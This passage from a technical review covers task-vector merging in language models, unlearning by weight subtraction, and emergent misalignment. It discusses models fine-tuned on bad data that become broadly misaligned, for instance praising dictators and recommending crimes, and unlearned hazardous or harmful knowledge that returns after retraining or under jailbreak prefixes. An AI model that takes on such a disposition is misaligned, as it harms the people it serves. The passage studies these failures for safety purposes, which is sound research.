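To help interpret the ratio, Zhu and colleagues also combined code vectors with random vectors of the same length and with vectors from other training runs on code. The table shows the results on code prompts.

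| Vector combined with a code vector | Interaction ratio |
|---|---|
| Random vector | 0.4% |
| Mathematics | 2.5% |
| Safety | 8.5% |
| Another run on code | 9.3% |

Random vectors combined almost perfectly, with ratios of 0.1% to 0.5% across four kinds of prompt. Vectors from two runs on the same task combined worst, although the researchers had predicted very little interference between them.

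The result for random vectors confirms that clean addition is weak evidence of separate components, as the theory suggested. A random vector encodes no skill or objective, and it may hardly change the model's outputs, as Ilharco and colleagues found for GPT-2. The merged model and the additive prediction would then both match the model with the code vector alone, so the ratio would be near zero. Two real task vectors could also add cleanly just because their effects are unrelated.

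High interference doesn't always mean damage. Suppose two runs on code each raise the probability of the correct first token from 50% to 90%, which multiplies the odds by 9. The additive prediction for the merged model is then odds of 81 to 1, or nearly 99%. A merged model that stayed at 90% would be as good as either specialist, but its shortfall from 99% would count as interference.

Zhu and colleagues caution that combining two runs of the same task doubles the distance moved in one direction, so the 9.3% reflects both the effect of relatedness and the curvature along that direction. They treat it only as an upper reference point.

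Their other measurements suggest that the doubling happens more in the outputs than in the weights. In the 1.5B model, the cosines between vectors from the same task were, on average, only about 0.02 higher than those between vectors from different tasks. If both cosines are small, the sum of two same-task vectors is hardly longer than the sum of two vectors from different tasks, but the same-task vectors still push the model towards the same answers. Comparing pairs only where α and β add up to 1 could reduce this problem, because two runs on the same task would then have about the combined effect of one.

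A different definition of interference can reverse the ranking. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) defines interference as the variance between task vectors at each weight, so identical vectors have zero interference. This definition suits averaging, because averaging two identical vectors gives the same vector, but it doesn't suit adding them at full strength, which doubles the change.

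### Why some merges collapse

In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) examine which merges lose the skills of the original models. They fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of eight tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, then merged each model's eight specialists using five methods. The table shows accuracy before and after merging by task arithmetic for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

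| Task | 3B: specialist → merged | 14B: specialist → merged |
|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews (SST-2) | 95.4 → 93.6 | 97.1 → 95.2 |
| Judging grammar (CoLA) | 82.7 → 81.2 | 88.1 → 81.4 |
| Recognising paraphrases (MRPC) | 89.5 → 75.5 | 90.4 → 78.7 |
| Recognising duplicate questions (QQP) | 84.2 → 62.6 | 88.7 → 62.4 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WNLI) | 73.2 → 38.0 | 84.5 → 11.3 |

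The other three tasks lost between 2% and 8% of their accuracy. The paraphrase, duplicate-question and pronoun tasks also did badly under most of the other methods. Cao and colleagues also merged 25 random groups of eight public adapters for Mistral-7B. In two-thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30% of its performance, and only one group had no loss above 10%.

They conclude that collapse depends mainly on the tasks, because a statistical test found a strong effect of task and no significant effect of merging method. But the method clearly matters in some cases. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average loss was 66% with DARE, which drops entries at random, and 22% with task arithmetic.

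Some of these scores don't look like a simple loss of skill. The pronoun test has yes-or-no answers, so 11.3% is far below chance. As with CLIP's digit scores after subtraction, the model must have been systematically wrong, unless the scoring program didn't recognise its answers. On duplicate questions, all five merged versions of Qwen2.5-7B scored exactly 63.2%, which suggests that they gave the same answer to every question.

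Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of the Qwen2.5-3B specialists to find out what predicts collapse. They compared the losses with four measures of conflict between the weight changes, including the cosine and the share of weights that changed in opposite directions. None of the four correlated with the losses to a statistically significant degree. They also ran the specialists on the same inputs and measured the distance between their hidden states in the last layer. This distance was significantly related to the losses for all of the five methods except DARE.

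Hidden states could be more informative than conflict between weights. Suppose two specialists represent the same sentence at positions 0 and 10 along some direction. Wherever a merged model puts the sentence, it will be at least 5 away from one of them. If the specialists put it at 4 and 6, the merged model can be within 1 of both. Conflict between weights is a poor guide to this distance because some weights hardly affect the hidden states on the relevant inputs, so opposite changes to those weights do little harm.

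Cao and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. If Δ is the distance between the two specialists that are furthest apart, then any merged model has an average squared distance of at least Δ²/4 from at least one specialist. The paper's introduction gives a higher minimum of about Δ²/2, but the theorem shows only that some merged model can achieve that figure. The proof that it is achievable assumes that averaging weights averages hidden states. They derive this assumption from linear mode connectivity, but the property they need is closer to cross-task linearity.

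The advantage of hidden states over weight conflict is also smaller than the significance tests suggest. With 28 pairs, the reported p-values of 0.001 to 0.006 correspond to correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6, compared with about 0.3 for the best measure of weight conflict. The pairs also aren't independent. The pronoun specialist appears in seven of them, and its hidden states are unusually far from those of the others, so it may account for much of the correlation. Hidden states don't explain the result for paraphrases either. In the eight-way merge of the 3B model, the paraphrase specialist was about as similar to the others as the textual entailment specialist was, but it lost three times as large a share of its accuracy.

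### Merges that add up and still fail

A merge can fail even when the effects of its vectors add perfectly, because their sum may be harmful. Zhu tested this on a merge of six adapters, each with a coefficient of 1.5. The code specialists scored about 0.9 on a simple coding test, while the merged models scored 0.40, 0.19 and 0.67 with the three seeds. Zhu calculated the part of the hidden states that the adapters' separate effects did not predict, then subtracted it while the merged model was running. The most thorough version subtracted it at every token, and the models still scored only 0.25 to 0.39.

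Lowering the coefficients restored performance, so most of the damage seems to come from the size of the separate changes rather than their interaction. This fits the local-linearity reading, and the same could happen with two preferences. However, removing only a quarter of the interaction raised the code score with all three seeds, by between 0.01 and 0.24, which complicates this explanation.

Zhu also compared four ways of merging the same six adapters. Trimming keeps only the largest fifth of each vector's entries, and TIES also resolves cases where vectors change the same weight in opposite directions.

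| Method | Code score | Interaction ratio | Distance of hidden states from specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 0.84 | 93% | 26.7 |
| Trimming | 0.73 | 77% | 31.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.42 | 64% | 38.1 |
| DARE | 0.18 | 68% | 44.7 |

The interaction ratio ranked the methods backwards, and the method with the highest ratio preserved the most coding skill. The distance between hidden states ranked them correctly. The ratios are hard to compare, though, because each method had its own additive prediction. With a shared prediction, all four ratios were almost the same. In a 7B model, the distance between hidden states again ranked the methods correctly where performance had fallen most, and the interaction ratio no longer ranked them backwards. These results agree with those of Cao and colleagues, but four methods are too few to show how reliable the hidden-state distance is in general.

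### Whether weight geometry predicts interference

Comparing hidden states requires running the models, so predicting the result of a merge from the task vectors alone would take less computation. Ilharco and colleagues had speculated that vectors at right angles interfere less. Zhu and colleagues found that summaries of the weights, such as cosine, did not predict interference for new pairs. In the companion study, the rank correlation with interference across nine new pairs was 0.25 for cosine and about 0.64 for the size of the non-additive part of the hidden states. With so few pairs, neither correlation is statistically significant.

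*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha et al., 2026) compared two ways of merging adapters for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to test whether geometry explains interference. One method averaged the weight changes in the usual way, and the other averaged their directions and lengths separately. If overlap between directions caused most of the interference, the second method should have helped, but the two gave nearly identical results. The angles between adapters didn't predict performance either. This is weak evidence against a geometric explanation, however, because the merged models answered only 0.5% to 1.2% of the test questions correctly, which left little difference in performance to explain.

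A larger study of image models found that some geometric measures do help predict how well merging works. *Demystifying Mergeability* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned CLIP on 20 tasks, merged all 190 pairs, and combined 28 measures into a score to predict how much accuracy each merged model would keep. On pairs that included a task not used to fit the score, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the model and merging method. For task arithmetic, it was 0.45 in one model and 0.62 in the other.

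The most useful measures compared the gradients of the two specialists' losses, estimated from ten images per task. Leaving out these measures lowered the average correlation by 0.13 to 0.15. Leaving out the lengths of the task vectors and the angles between them lowered it by only about 0.01. The small drop may understate how useful the lengths and angles are, because several of the remaining measures depend on them.

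Pairs of task vectors kept more accuracy when the two vectors had their strongest effects on the same input directions, which contradicts the idea that task vectors should be as separate as possible. This result is compatible with the high interaction ratio for two runs on the same task. Related changes can combine non-additively and still preserve accuracy, because both push the model towards similar answers.

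Earlier findings on cosine similarity also conflict. McClendon describes one experiment in which raising the cosine between task vectors made a merged model collapse, even though each specialist performed as well as before. In another study, cosine was only weakly related to how much merging helped, and vectors with a small overall cosine still overlapped heavily in their strongest directions.

Part of the difficulty is that an angle between task vectors takes no account of the inputs. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) concludes that making weight changes orthogonal is enough only when the inputs vary equally in every direction. For a single output that is linear in its weights, the average product of two changes' effects is

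τ_Aᵀ Σ τ_B

where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs x, a matrix that describes which directions the inputs vary in. Consider the perpendicular changes (1, 1) and (1, −1). On the input (1, 0), both raise the output by 1. On (0, 1), one raises it by 1 and the other lowers it by 1. On (1, 1), the first raises it by 2 and the second has no effect. The same two task vectors can therefore reinforce each other, cancel out or leave each other alone, depending on the input, although the angle between them is always 90 degrees.

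## Whether subtracting a weight change removes a disposition

Subtracting a task vector made GPT-2 write toxic text less often. An edit can lower the rate of a behaviour by removing whatever produces it, or by only suppressing the behaviour, which leaves its cause intact but less likely to take effect. Suppressed behaviour can return when the prompts change or when someone trains the model further, so a developer who wants to subtract a bad disposition needs to know which has happened.

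### What would show removal

Suppose the strength of a behaviour is the product of two weights, a gate g and a skill s, which start at 1 and 2. One edit sets g to 0, which lowers the strength from 2 to 0. Another sets both weights to 0.1, which lowers it to 0.01. Tests of the output would hardly distinguish the two edits, but retraining would. Two steps of gradient descent on the loss ½(gs − 2)², with a learning rate of 0.1, bring the strength back to 1.31 after the first edit but only to 0.02 after the second.

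Training can also teach a network a behaviour it never had, so the speed at which the behaviour returns in the edited model should be compared with the speed at which a model that never learned it picks it up. If both models need the same amount of training, the retraining test gives no sign that the subtraction left anything behind.

Quick relearning is ambiguous evidence that a disposition survived the edit, because a model that is able to write insults but not inclined to would also relearn the habit quickly. A more specific test would retrain the edited model on toxic text about one topic and check whether toxicity returns on all the others. If it spreads further than in a never-toxic model given the same retraining, the edit probably left a general disposition in place.

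### Follow-ups to toxicity subtraction

The early follow-ups mostly measured how far subtraction could lower a score. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning a language model on harmful text and then subtracting the resulting weight change did not remove all the harmful knowledge. *NegMerge* (2024) found that forgetting by subtraction depends heavily on the fine-tuning settings, and that each fine-tuned model needs its own search for a scaling coefficient. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) lists sensitivity to fine-tuning settings as the method's main weakness.

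Theoretical results from that period bound the harm to other tasks but do not guarantee that the model forgets the target task. A theorem in *Task Vector Bases* (2025) limits how much subtracting one task vector can raise the loss on other tasks, provided the vectors are nearly orthogonal and fine-tuning moved the weights only a little. It sets no minimum for the increase in loss on the target task, so an edit with a scaling coefficient close to zero would satisfy the theorem and leave performance on that task almost unchanged.

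*UniDetox* (2025) connects subtraction to ordinary training. Its method fine-tunes a model on text that the original model rates as more probable than a toxic copy does. To first order, the difference between the two log-probabilities is

(θ_base − θ_toxic) · ∇log p_base(x)

Training on text with a high score therefore moves the weights roughly opposite to the toxic task vector. If a little of this training has much the same effect as subtracting the vector, a little training in the vector's direction might undo the subtraction.

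The best result for LLaMA-2-7B came from Damirchi and colleagues, who subtracted only the part of each toxicity vector that it did not share with other fine-tuning runs. That part depends on which other runs the researchers include. When they included more, general ability declined more slowly as the subtraction got stronger. The toxicity vectors came from fine-tuning on the same two datasets that supplied the test prompts, so the low scores don't show how the model would behave on other kinds of toxic prompt. A rival method, which uses probes to select rows of the weight matrices and edits only those, did about as well. Its toxicity score was 7.8 points higher on one dataset and 0.7 points lower on the other.

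*Unmerge* (2026) uses a stricter standard. Its method starts from a model fine-tuned on a mixture of wanted and unwanted data. It learns a task vector for the unwanted data from that data's inputs, without training a separate model on it, and subtracts the vector. It then compares what remains with the task vector of a model retrained on the wanted data alone. This comparison is closer to a test of removal than a low toxicity score is, because the retrained model was never trained on the unwanted data.

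### What retraining restores

Much of the evidence on relearning concerns gradient ascent, which matches subtraction only for a single training step. These results are therefore only indirect evidence about subtraction.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) applied several tests to the language model Yi-6B after gradient ascent.

| Condition | Score on the unlearned material |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 78.9 |
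| After unlearning | 0.00 |
| Weights stored at lower precision | 0.00 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 0.01 |
| Reworded prompts | 0.03 |
| Prompts with a jailbreak prefix | 0.03 |
| After relearning | 78.2 |

Judged by the prompts alone, this model had forgotten everything. Retraining brought back nearly all of it.

Recovery can also be fast. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), Qwen3-8B originally scored 64.8% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge. Gradient ascent lowered the score to 38.9%. Retraining on 100 held-out samples from the same subject raised it to 61.0% within 25 steps and to 64.5% after 100 steps. A more targeted method slowed the recovery, but the score still reached 58.4% after 100 steps.

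A low score before retraining can even be a bad sign. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), the unlearning methods that looked best before retraining allowed the most unwanted knowledge to return afterward. Two of them had lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the unwanted material almost to chance, and retraining raised it by 27 and 28 points. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation. Unlearning methods mostly change a model's internal representations along the directions in which those representations vary most, and retraining easily reverses those changes, while changes along minor directions last longer.

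Recovery after retraining does not always show that a behaviour was only suppressed. Gradient ascent damaged Zephyr-7B as a whole. Retraining then raised its accuracy on the unwanted material by 17 points, but it also raised accuracy on general questions from 26% to 55%, so part of the recovery was repair of the general damage. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) adds that fine-tuning can put new information into a model. In its experiments, relearning tended to take fewer samples when the data had the same format as the unlearning data. A convincing test of a subtracted model would therefore track general ability and apply the same retraining to a model that had never learned the behaviour.

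### Emergent misalignment and the persona subspace

In emergent misalignment, narrow training brings out a broad disposition. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a language model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code could praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found emergent misalignment under many other conditions, including reinforcement learning.

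*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the most detailed attempt to remove such a disposition. It compares two explanations. According to the inference account, bad training data is evidence about what sort of author the model is imitating, and the model uses its representation of that author everywhere. This implies a real common disposition. According to the accumulation account, training pushes the weights in directions that serve the narrow task, and some of those directions happen to affect other behaviour as well. Like the local-linearity reading of task arithmetic, this account needs only shared weights.

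Nadaf looked for the author representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. He ran the same text through the model twice, once after a system prompt describing a dangerously reckless writer and once after a prompt describing a careful one. Since only the prompt changed, the difference between the 5,120-dimensional hidden states reflects the description of the writer. For each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code), he kept the four directions that captured most of this difference.

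The four subspaces overlap by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random subspaces would overlap by 0.0008. Exceeding the random level is easy, because any contrast that looks alike in every domain will produce a high overlap. Subspaces for writing style, built the same way, overlap by 0.80. About 82% of the persona subspace lies outside the style subspace, so the two are distinct, but this geometry can't show that the persona subspace affects behaviour.

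Nadaf tested its effect by projecting the subspace out of the activations. If the columns of U are the subspace's directions and h is a hidden state, the projection is

h → h − UUᵀh

The operation deletes the part of h that lies in the subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. He applied it throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, and in other runs to the gradients of the matrices that write into the hidden state. A judge model rated the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

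| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Same training without it | Narrow behaviour learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace projected out of activations | 0.0% | 27.7% | 0.000 (0.902 without it) |
| Random subspace projected out of activations | 27.5% | 27.7% | – |
| Subspace projected out of weight gradients | 26.6% | 26.7% | 0.819 (0.902 without it) |

Adding the subspace to the model without any fine-tuning also produced misalignment. As more of it was added, the rate of misalignment rose from zero to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while adding a random vector of the same size had no effect. Both results suggest that a structure that can cause broad misalignment exists before the harmful training.

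The projection that produced the zero in the table also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice in the domain it was training on. Nadaf points out that being a reckless adviser on one subject may itself be part of the disposition, which would explain why both disappeared together. The judge also measured both on the same alignment scale, so a projection that made every answer look aligned would lower both scores. The projection may have removed either a misaligned persona or the model's capacity to represent any bad character. The random subspace is also an imperfect control, since it probably carries less of the model's normal activity than the persona subspace does.

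Once the disposition had formed, the subspace accounted for much less of it. Projecting the subspace out of a finished misaligned model's activations removed 36% of the misalignment (95% interval 17% to 52%). *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports a similar partial effect in the larger Qwen2.5-32B, where deleting a persona direction cut the rate of misalignment from 21% to 10%. In both cases, something outside the deleted directions still produced misaligned answers.

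Subtracting the persona direction during training can increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt steered models away from this direction while fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32B model and from about 24% to 50% in a 7B model. Random directions had no such effect, and the result held across three training seeds at each size. Projection sets a hidden state's value along the persona direction to 0, whereas steering subtracts a fixed amount and can make the value negative. For example, subtracting 3 from a value of 2 leaves −1. According to Nadaf's summary of the mechanism Drake and Eberstadt propose, training then compensates for this negative value. A task vector with a negative coefficient is also a fixed shift, so it can overshoot too, as it apparently did when CLIP's accuracy on digits fell below chance.

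### Three weight edits that failed

Subtracting the whole task vector from a misaligned model would restore the original weights, which would remove the misalignment along with everything else the model learned in fine-tuning. It would be more useful to subtract only the disposition, and Nadaf tried three edits intended to do this.

He measured their effects with a log-probability margin:

margin = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

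The answers are fixed, and the margin is averaged over many prompts. It is measured in nats, and each additional nat multiplies the odds of the misaligned answer by about 2.7. None of the three tests sampled answers from the edited models, so they measure changes in the relative probability of given texts, not how often a model would give a bad answer.

The edit closest to task arithmetic split the weight change of a finished model into a part inside the persona subspace and a remainder:

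ΔW_persona = PPᵀΔW

Here the columns of P are twelve persona directions taken from three layers. Nadaf subtracted ΔW_persona from three public models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Broad misalignment did not fall significantly more than the narrow behaviour in any of the three. ΔW_persona made up only 0.3% of the weight change. If that share refers to squared size, it is barely more than the 0.23% that twelve random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space would contain on average.

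A disposition can be strong in the activations even if fine-tuning barely changes the weights that write to the persona direction. Suppose the activation along that direction is a · x, where a is a weight and x is a signal from earlier layers. If a is 2 and fine-tuning raises x from 0 to 1, the activation rises from 0 to 2 although a hasn't changed, so there is no change in a to subtract. This could also explain why projecting the subspace out of the gradients had no effect, since earlier layers could still learn to send signals that later layers already turn into the persona.

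Another edit tested whether a standing disposition is separate from the ability to portray a bad character on request. Nadaf took a direction for the disposition, removed its overlap with the directions for portraying bad characters, and deleted the rest from the original model's weights. The misalignment margin fell by 0.23 nats and the margin for portraying bad characters fell by 0.46, whereas a selective edit would have lowered the misalignment margin more. The difference was not statistically significant, and this was the least sensitive of the three tests.

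In the remaining edit, which tested suppression directly, Nadaf deleted the persona directions from the output of six weight matrices in the model that had never been fine-tuned, then added the leading persona direction back to the activations in increasing doses. If the edit had removed the disposition, bringing it back should have taken a larger dose. In both the edited and the unedited model, the margin passed a threshold of 4 nats above its starting value at a dose of 0.15. The edited model was slightly more sensitive, with the margin rising 1.21 times as steeply (95% interval 1.12 to 1.37). Adding a random direction never raised the margin to the threshold.

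Nadaf then extracted the persona directions again from the edited model. About 97% of what he found lay inside the subspace he had cleared. He had done no further training, so the weights had not changed since the edit. The figure describes what the activations still contained.

However, this edit was a weak attempt at removal. It changed only six of the model's 96 matrices that write into the hidden state, and the other 90 could still supply the persona direction. The edit also affected only what those six matrices add, so it couldn't block a direction that Nadaf injected into the hidden state from outside. It left the layers that respond to the direction unchanged. The test shows that this edit suppressed at most part of the signal, and a more thorough edit might do better.

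Nadaf also gave the edited model a prompt meant to trigger the behaviour, without injecting anything. The margin rose, but the paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether it crossed the threshold, so this check is poor evidence that a prompt alone brings the behaviour back.

All three edits also rely on the assumption that the directions in which the persona shows up in the activations are the ones to delete from the weights, so their agreement is closer to one negative result than to three.

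### Joint training compared with added adapters

Nadaf also used task arithmetic to test the two accounts of emergent misalignment. He trained one model on a mixture of bad data from four domains. He then trained a separate adapter on each domain, using the same amount of that domain's data as the mixture contained, and added the four adapters together at full strength. He argues that if the accumulation account is right, the sum should match the jointly trained model. If the four domains are instead all evidence about a single author, joint training should produce more misalignment than adding the adapters.

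His main measure was the rise in the log-probability of misaligned answers alone. The table also shows the rise for aligned answers and the resulting change in the full margin, all in nats and relative to the original model.

| Model | Misaligned answers | Aligned answers | Full margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training on four bad domains | 128.2 | 83.9 | 44.4 |
| Four bad-data adapters added together | 115.6 | 62.1 | 53.5 |
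| Joint training on four harmless datasets | 115.2 | 77.2 | 38.0 |

Joint training raised the main measure by 12.6 nats more than adding the adapters did (95% interval 9.3 to 16.0). On the full margin the result reverses, with the added adapters 9.2 nats more misaligned (5.4 to 12.9). Nadaf chose the main measure before the experiment, so it was not picked for its result. But harmless training raised that measure by almost as much as adding the four bad adapters did, so most of the rise has little to do with bad data. Part of it may reflect the writing style of the fine-tuned models that produced all the test answers. The full margin should cancel any style that both kinds of answer share, which is a reason to take its reversed result seriously.

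The judged answers don't show whether spreading bad content over more domains makes a model more misaligned. The jointly trained model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for models trained on a single domain, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.15). A model trained on only code and finance reached 41.0%. The bad content itself clearly matters, since the model trained on harmless data gave misaligned answers 1.0% of the time.

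Even a clear gap between joint training and addition would be weak evidence for a common author. The two usually diverge after the first training step, and adding fully trained vectors at full strength can overshoot. Overshooting is a particular risk here because a quarter of the data had nearly the same effect on the main measure as all of it, so each of the four adapters already had almost the full effect. Adding the adapters at several smaller coefficients would be a fairer comparison.

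### A common disposition that is hard to detach

There is evidence for a common disposition apart from the merging test. Nadaf compared how fine-tuning had shifted the three public models' activations and found a similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 for random adapters. Training on bad financial advice raised the misalignment margin on medical questions by 51 nats, and training on bad medical advice raised it on financial questions by 11 nats. Drake and Eberstadt transplanted a persona direction into a model that shared only its pre-training with the source, and 2.8% of its answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions, which is a small effect in the expected direction.

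Some independent evidence also suggests that the structure exists before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations on test questions before harmful fine-tuning to predict how harmless its answers would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. Some of the rest must come from the training data, because the same model fine-tuned on different datasets went wrong on different questions.

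A common disposition need not be a single added part. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some of the original model's features are less active in misaligned models, and that strengthening several of them could realign the models. If misalignment is partly a loss of helpful activity, subtracting the persona would not restore it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that, in small artificial tasks, one direction easily induced misalignment but only partly reversed it. Similarly, Nadaf found that adding the persona subspace was enough to produce misalignment, but deleting it from a finished model removed only about a third of the misalignment.

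The best evidence for a detachable part comes from a different kind of weight edit. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, scored each weight by how much setting it to zero would hurt a target behaviour:

score = weight × (gradient of the loss on examples of the behaviour)

The researchers zeroed the weights that most supported the behaviour, except those that were also important for ordinary tasks. For emergent misalignment, they chose the weights using answers from a model already fine-tuned on one kind of bad advice. They then zeroed those weights in the original model and fine-tuned it.

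The models with deleted weights still learned the narrow bad behaviour but became less misaligned on unrelated questions. Deleting weights chosen using one domain usually also reduced the misalignment caused by another. Deleting random weights did not have this effect. These results meet several of the conditions for a separate part, because the same small set of weights mattered across training runs and deleting it preserved the narrow behaviour that Nadaf's projection eliminated.

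The experiments by Orgad and colleagues do not show that a disposition can be separated from the rest of a model. They deleted the selected weights before the harmful training, so they prevented the disposition from forming rather than removing it from a model that already had it. They also describe these weights as necessary but not sufficient. In their main experiment, on the ability to produce harmful answers, the model stopped working altogether when they kept only the selected weights and set all the others to zero.

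In that experiment, deleting between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers used techniques that bypass a model's refusals. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples afterward largely restored the harmful answers, although some of the new ones copied the form of harmful content without its substance. The deletion had disrupted the production of harmful text more than the knowledge behind it. It also made the models refuse some harmless questions about finance, so the deleted weights had other uses.

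How cleanly these parts separate may depend on a model's training history. Orgad and colleagues found that harmful behaviour was easier to delete selectively in safety-trained models than in their pre-trained versions, and that the same method couldn't selectively delete factual knowledge. Nadaf extracted the persona from an instruction-trained model, so he can't tell whether pre-training or later training created it. His results also cover only one model and one fine-tuning method, LoRA, and results can differ greatly between methods. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning.

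Nadaf did not try subtracting the most promising target, a set of eight output directions he calls the write core. He found these directions by comparing the weight changes of the three public models, which had them in common. In a new fine-tuning run on bad data, they accounted for 17% of the squared size of the adapters' output weights, about a hundred times the share expected by chance. The persona directions he had tried to subtract accounted for almost none of the weight change.

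Blocking the write core during training reduced misalignment modestly. The misalignment margin fell by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 for a random core, and the judged rate fell from 22.6% to 20.9%. Blocking the write core also lowered the margin for portraying bad characters on request from 9.3 to 3.5, which blocking the random core did not do. But Nadaf never deleted the write core from a finished model. The disposition would be detachable if deletion ended the broad misalignment while preserving the narrow behaviour, and if the misalignment then took as much retraining to return as it takes to appear in the original model.
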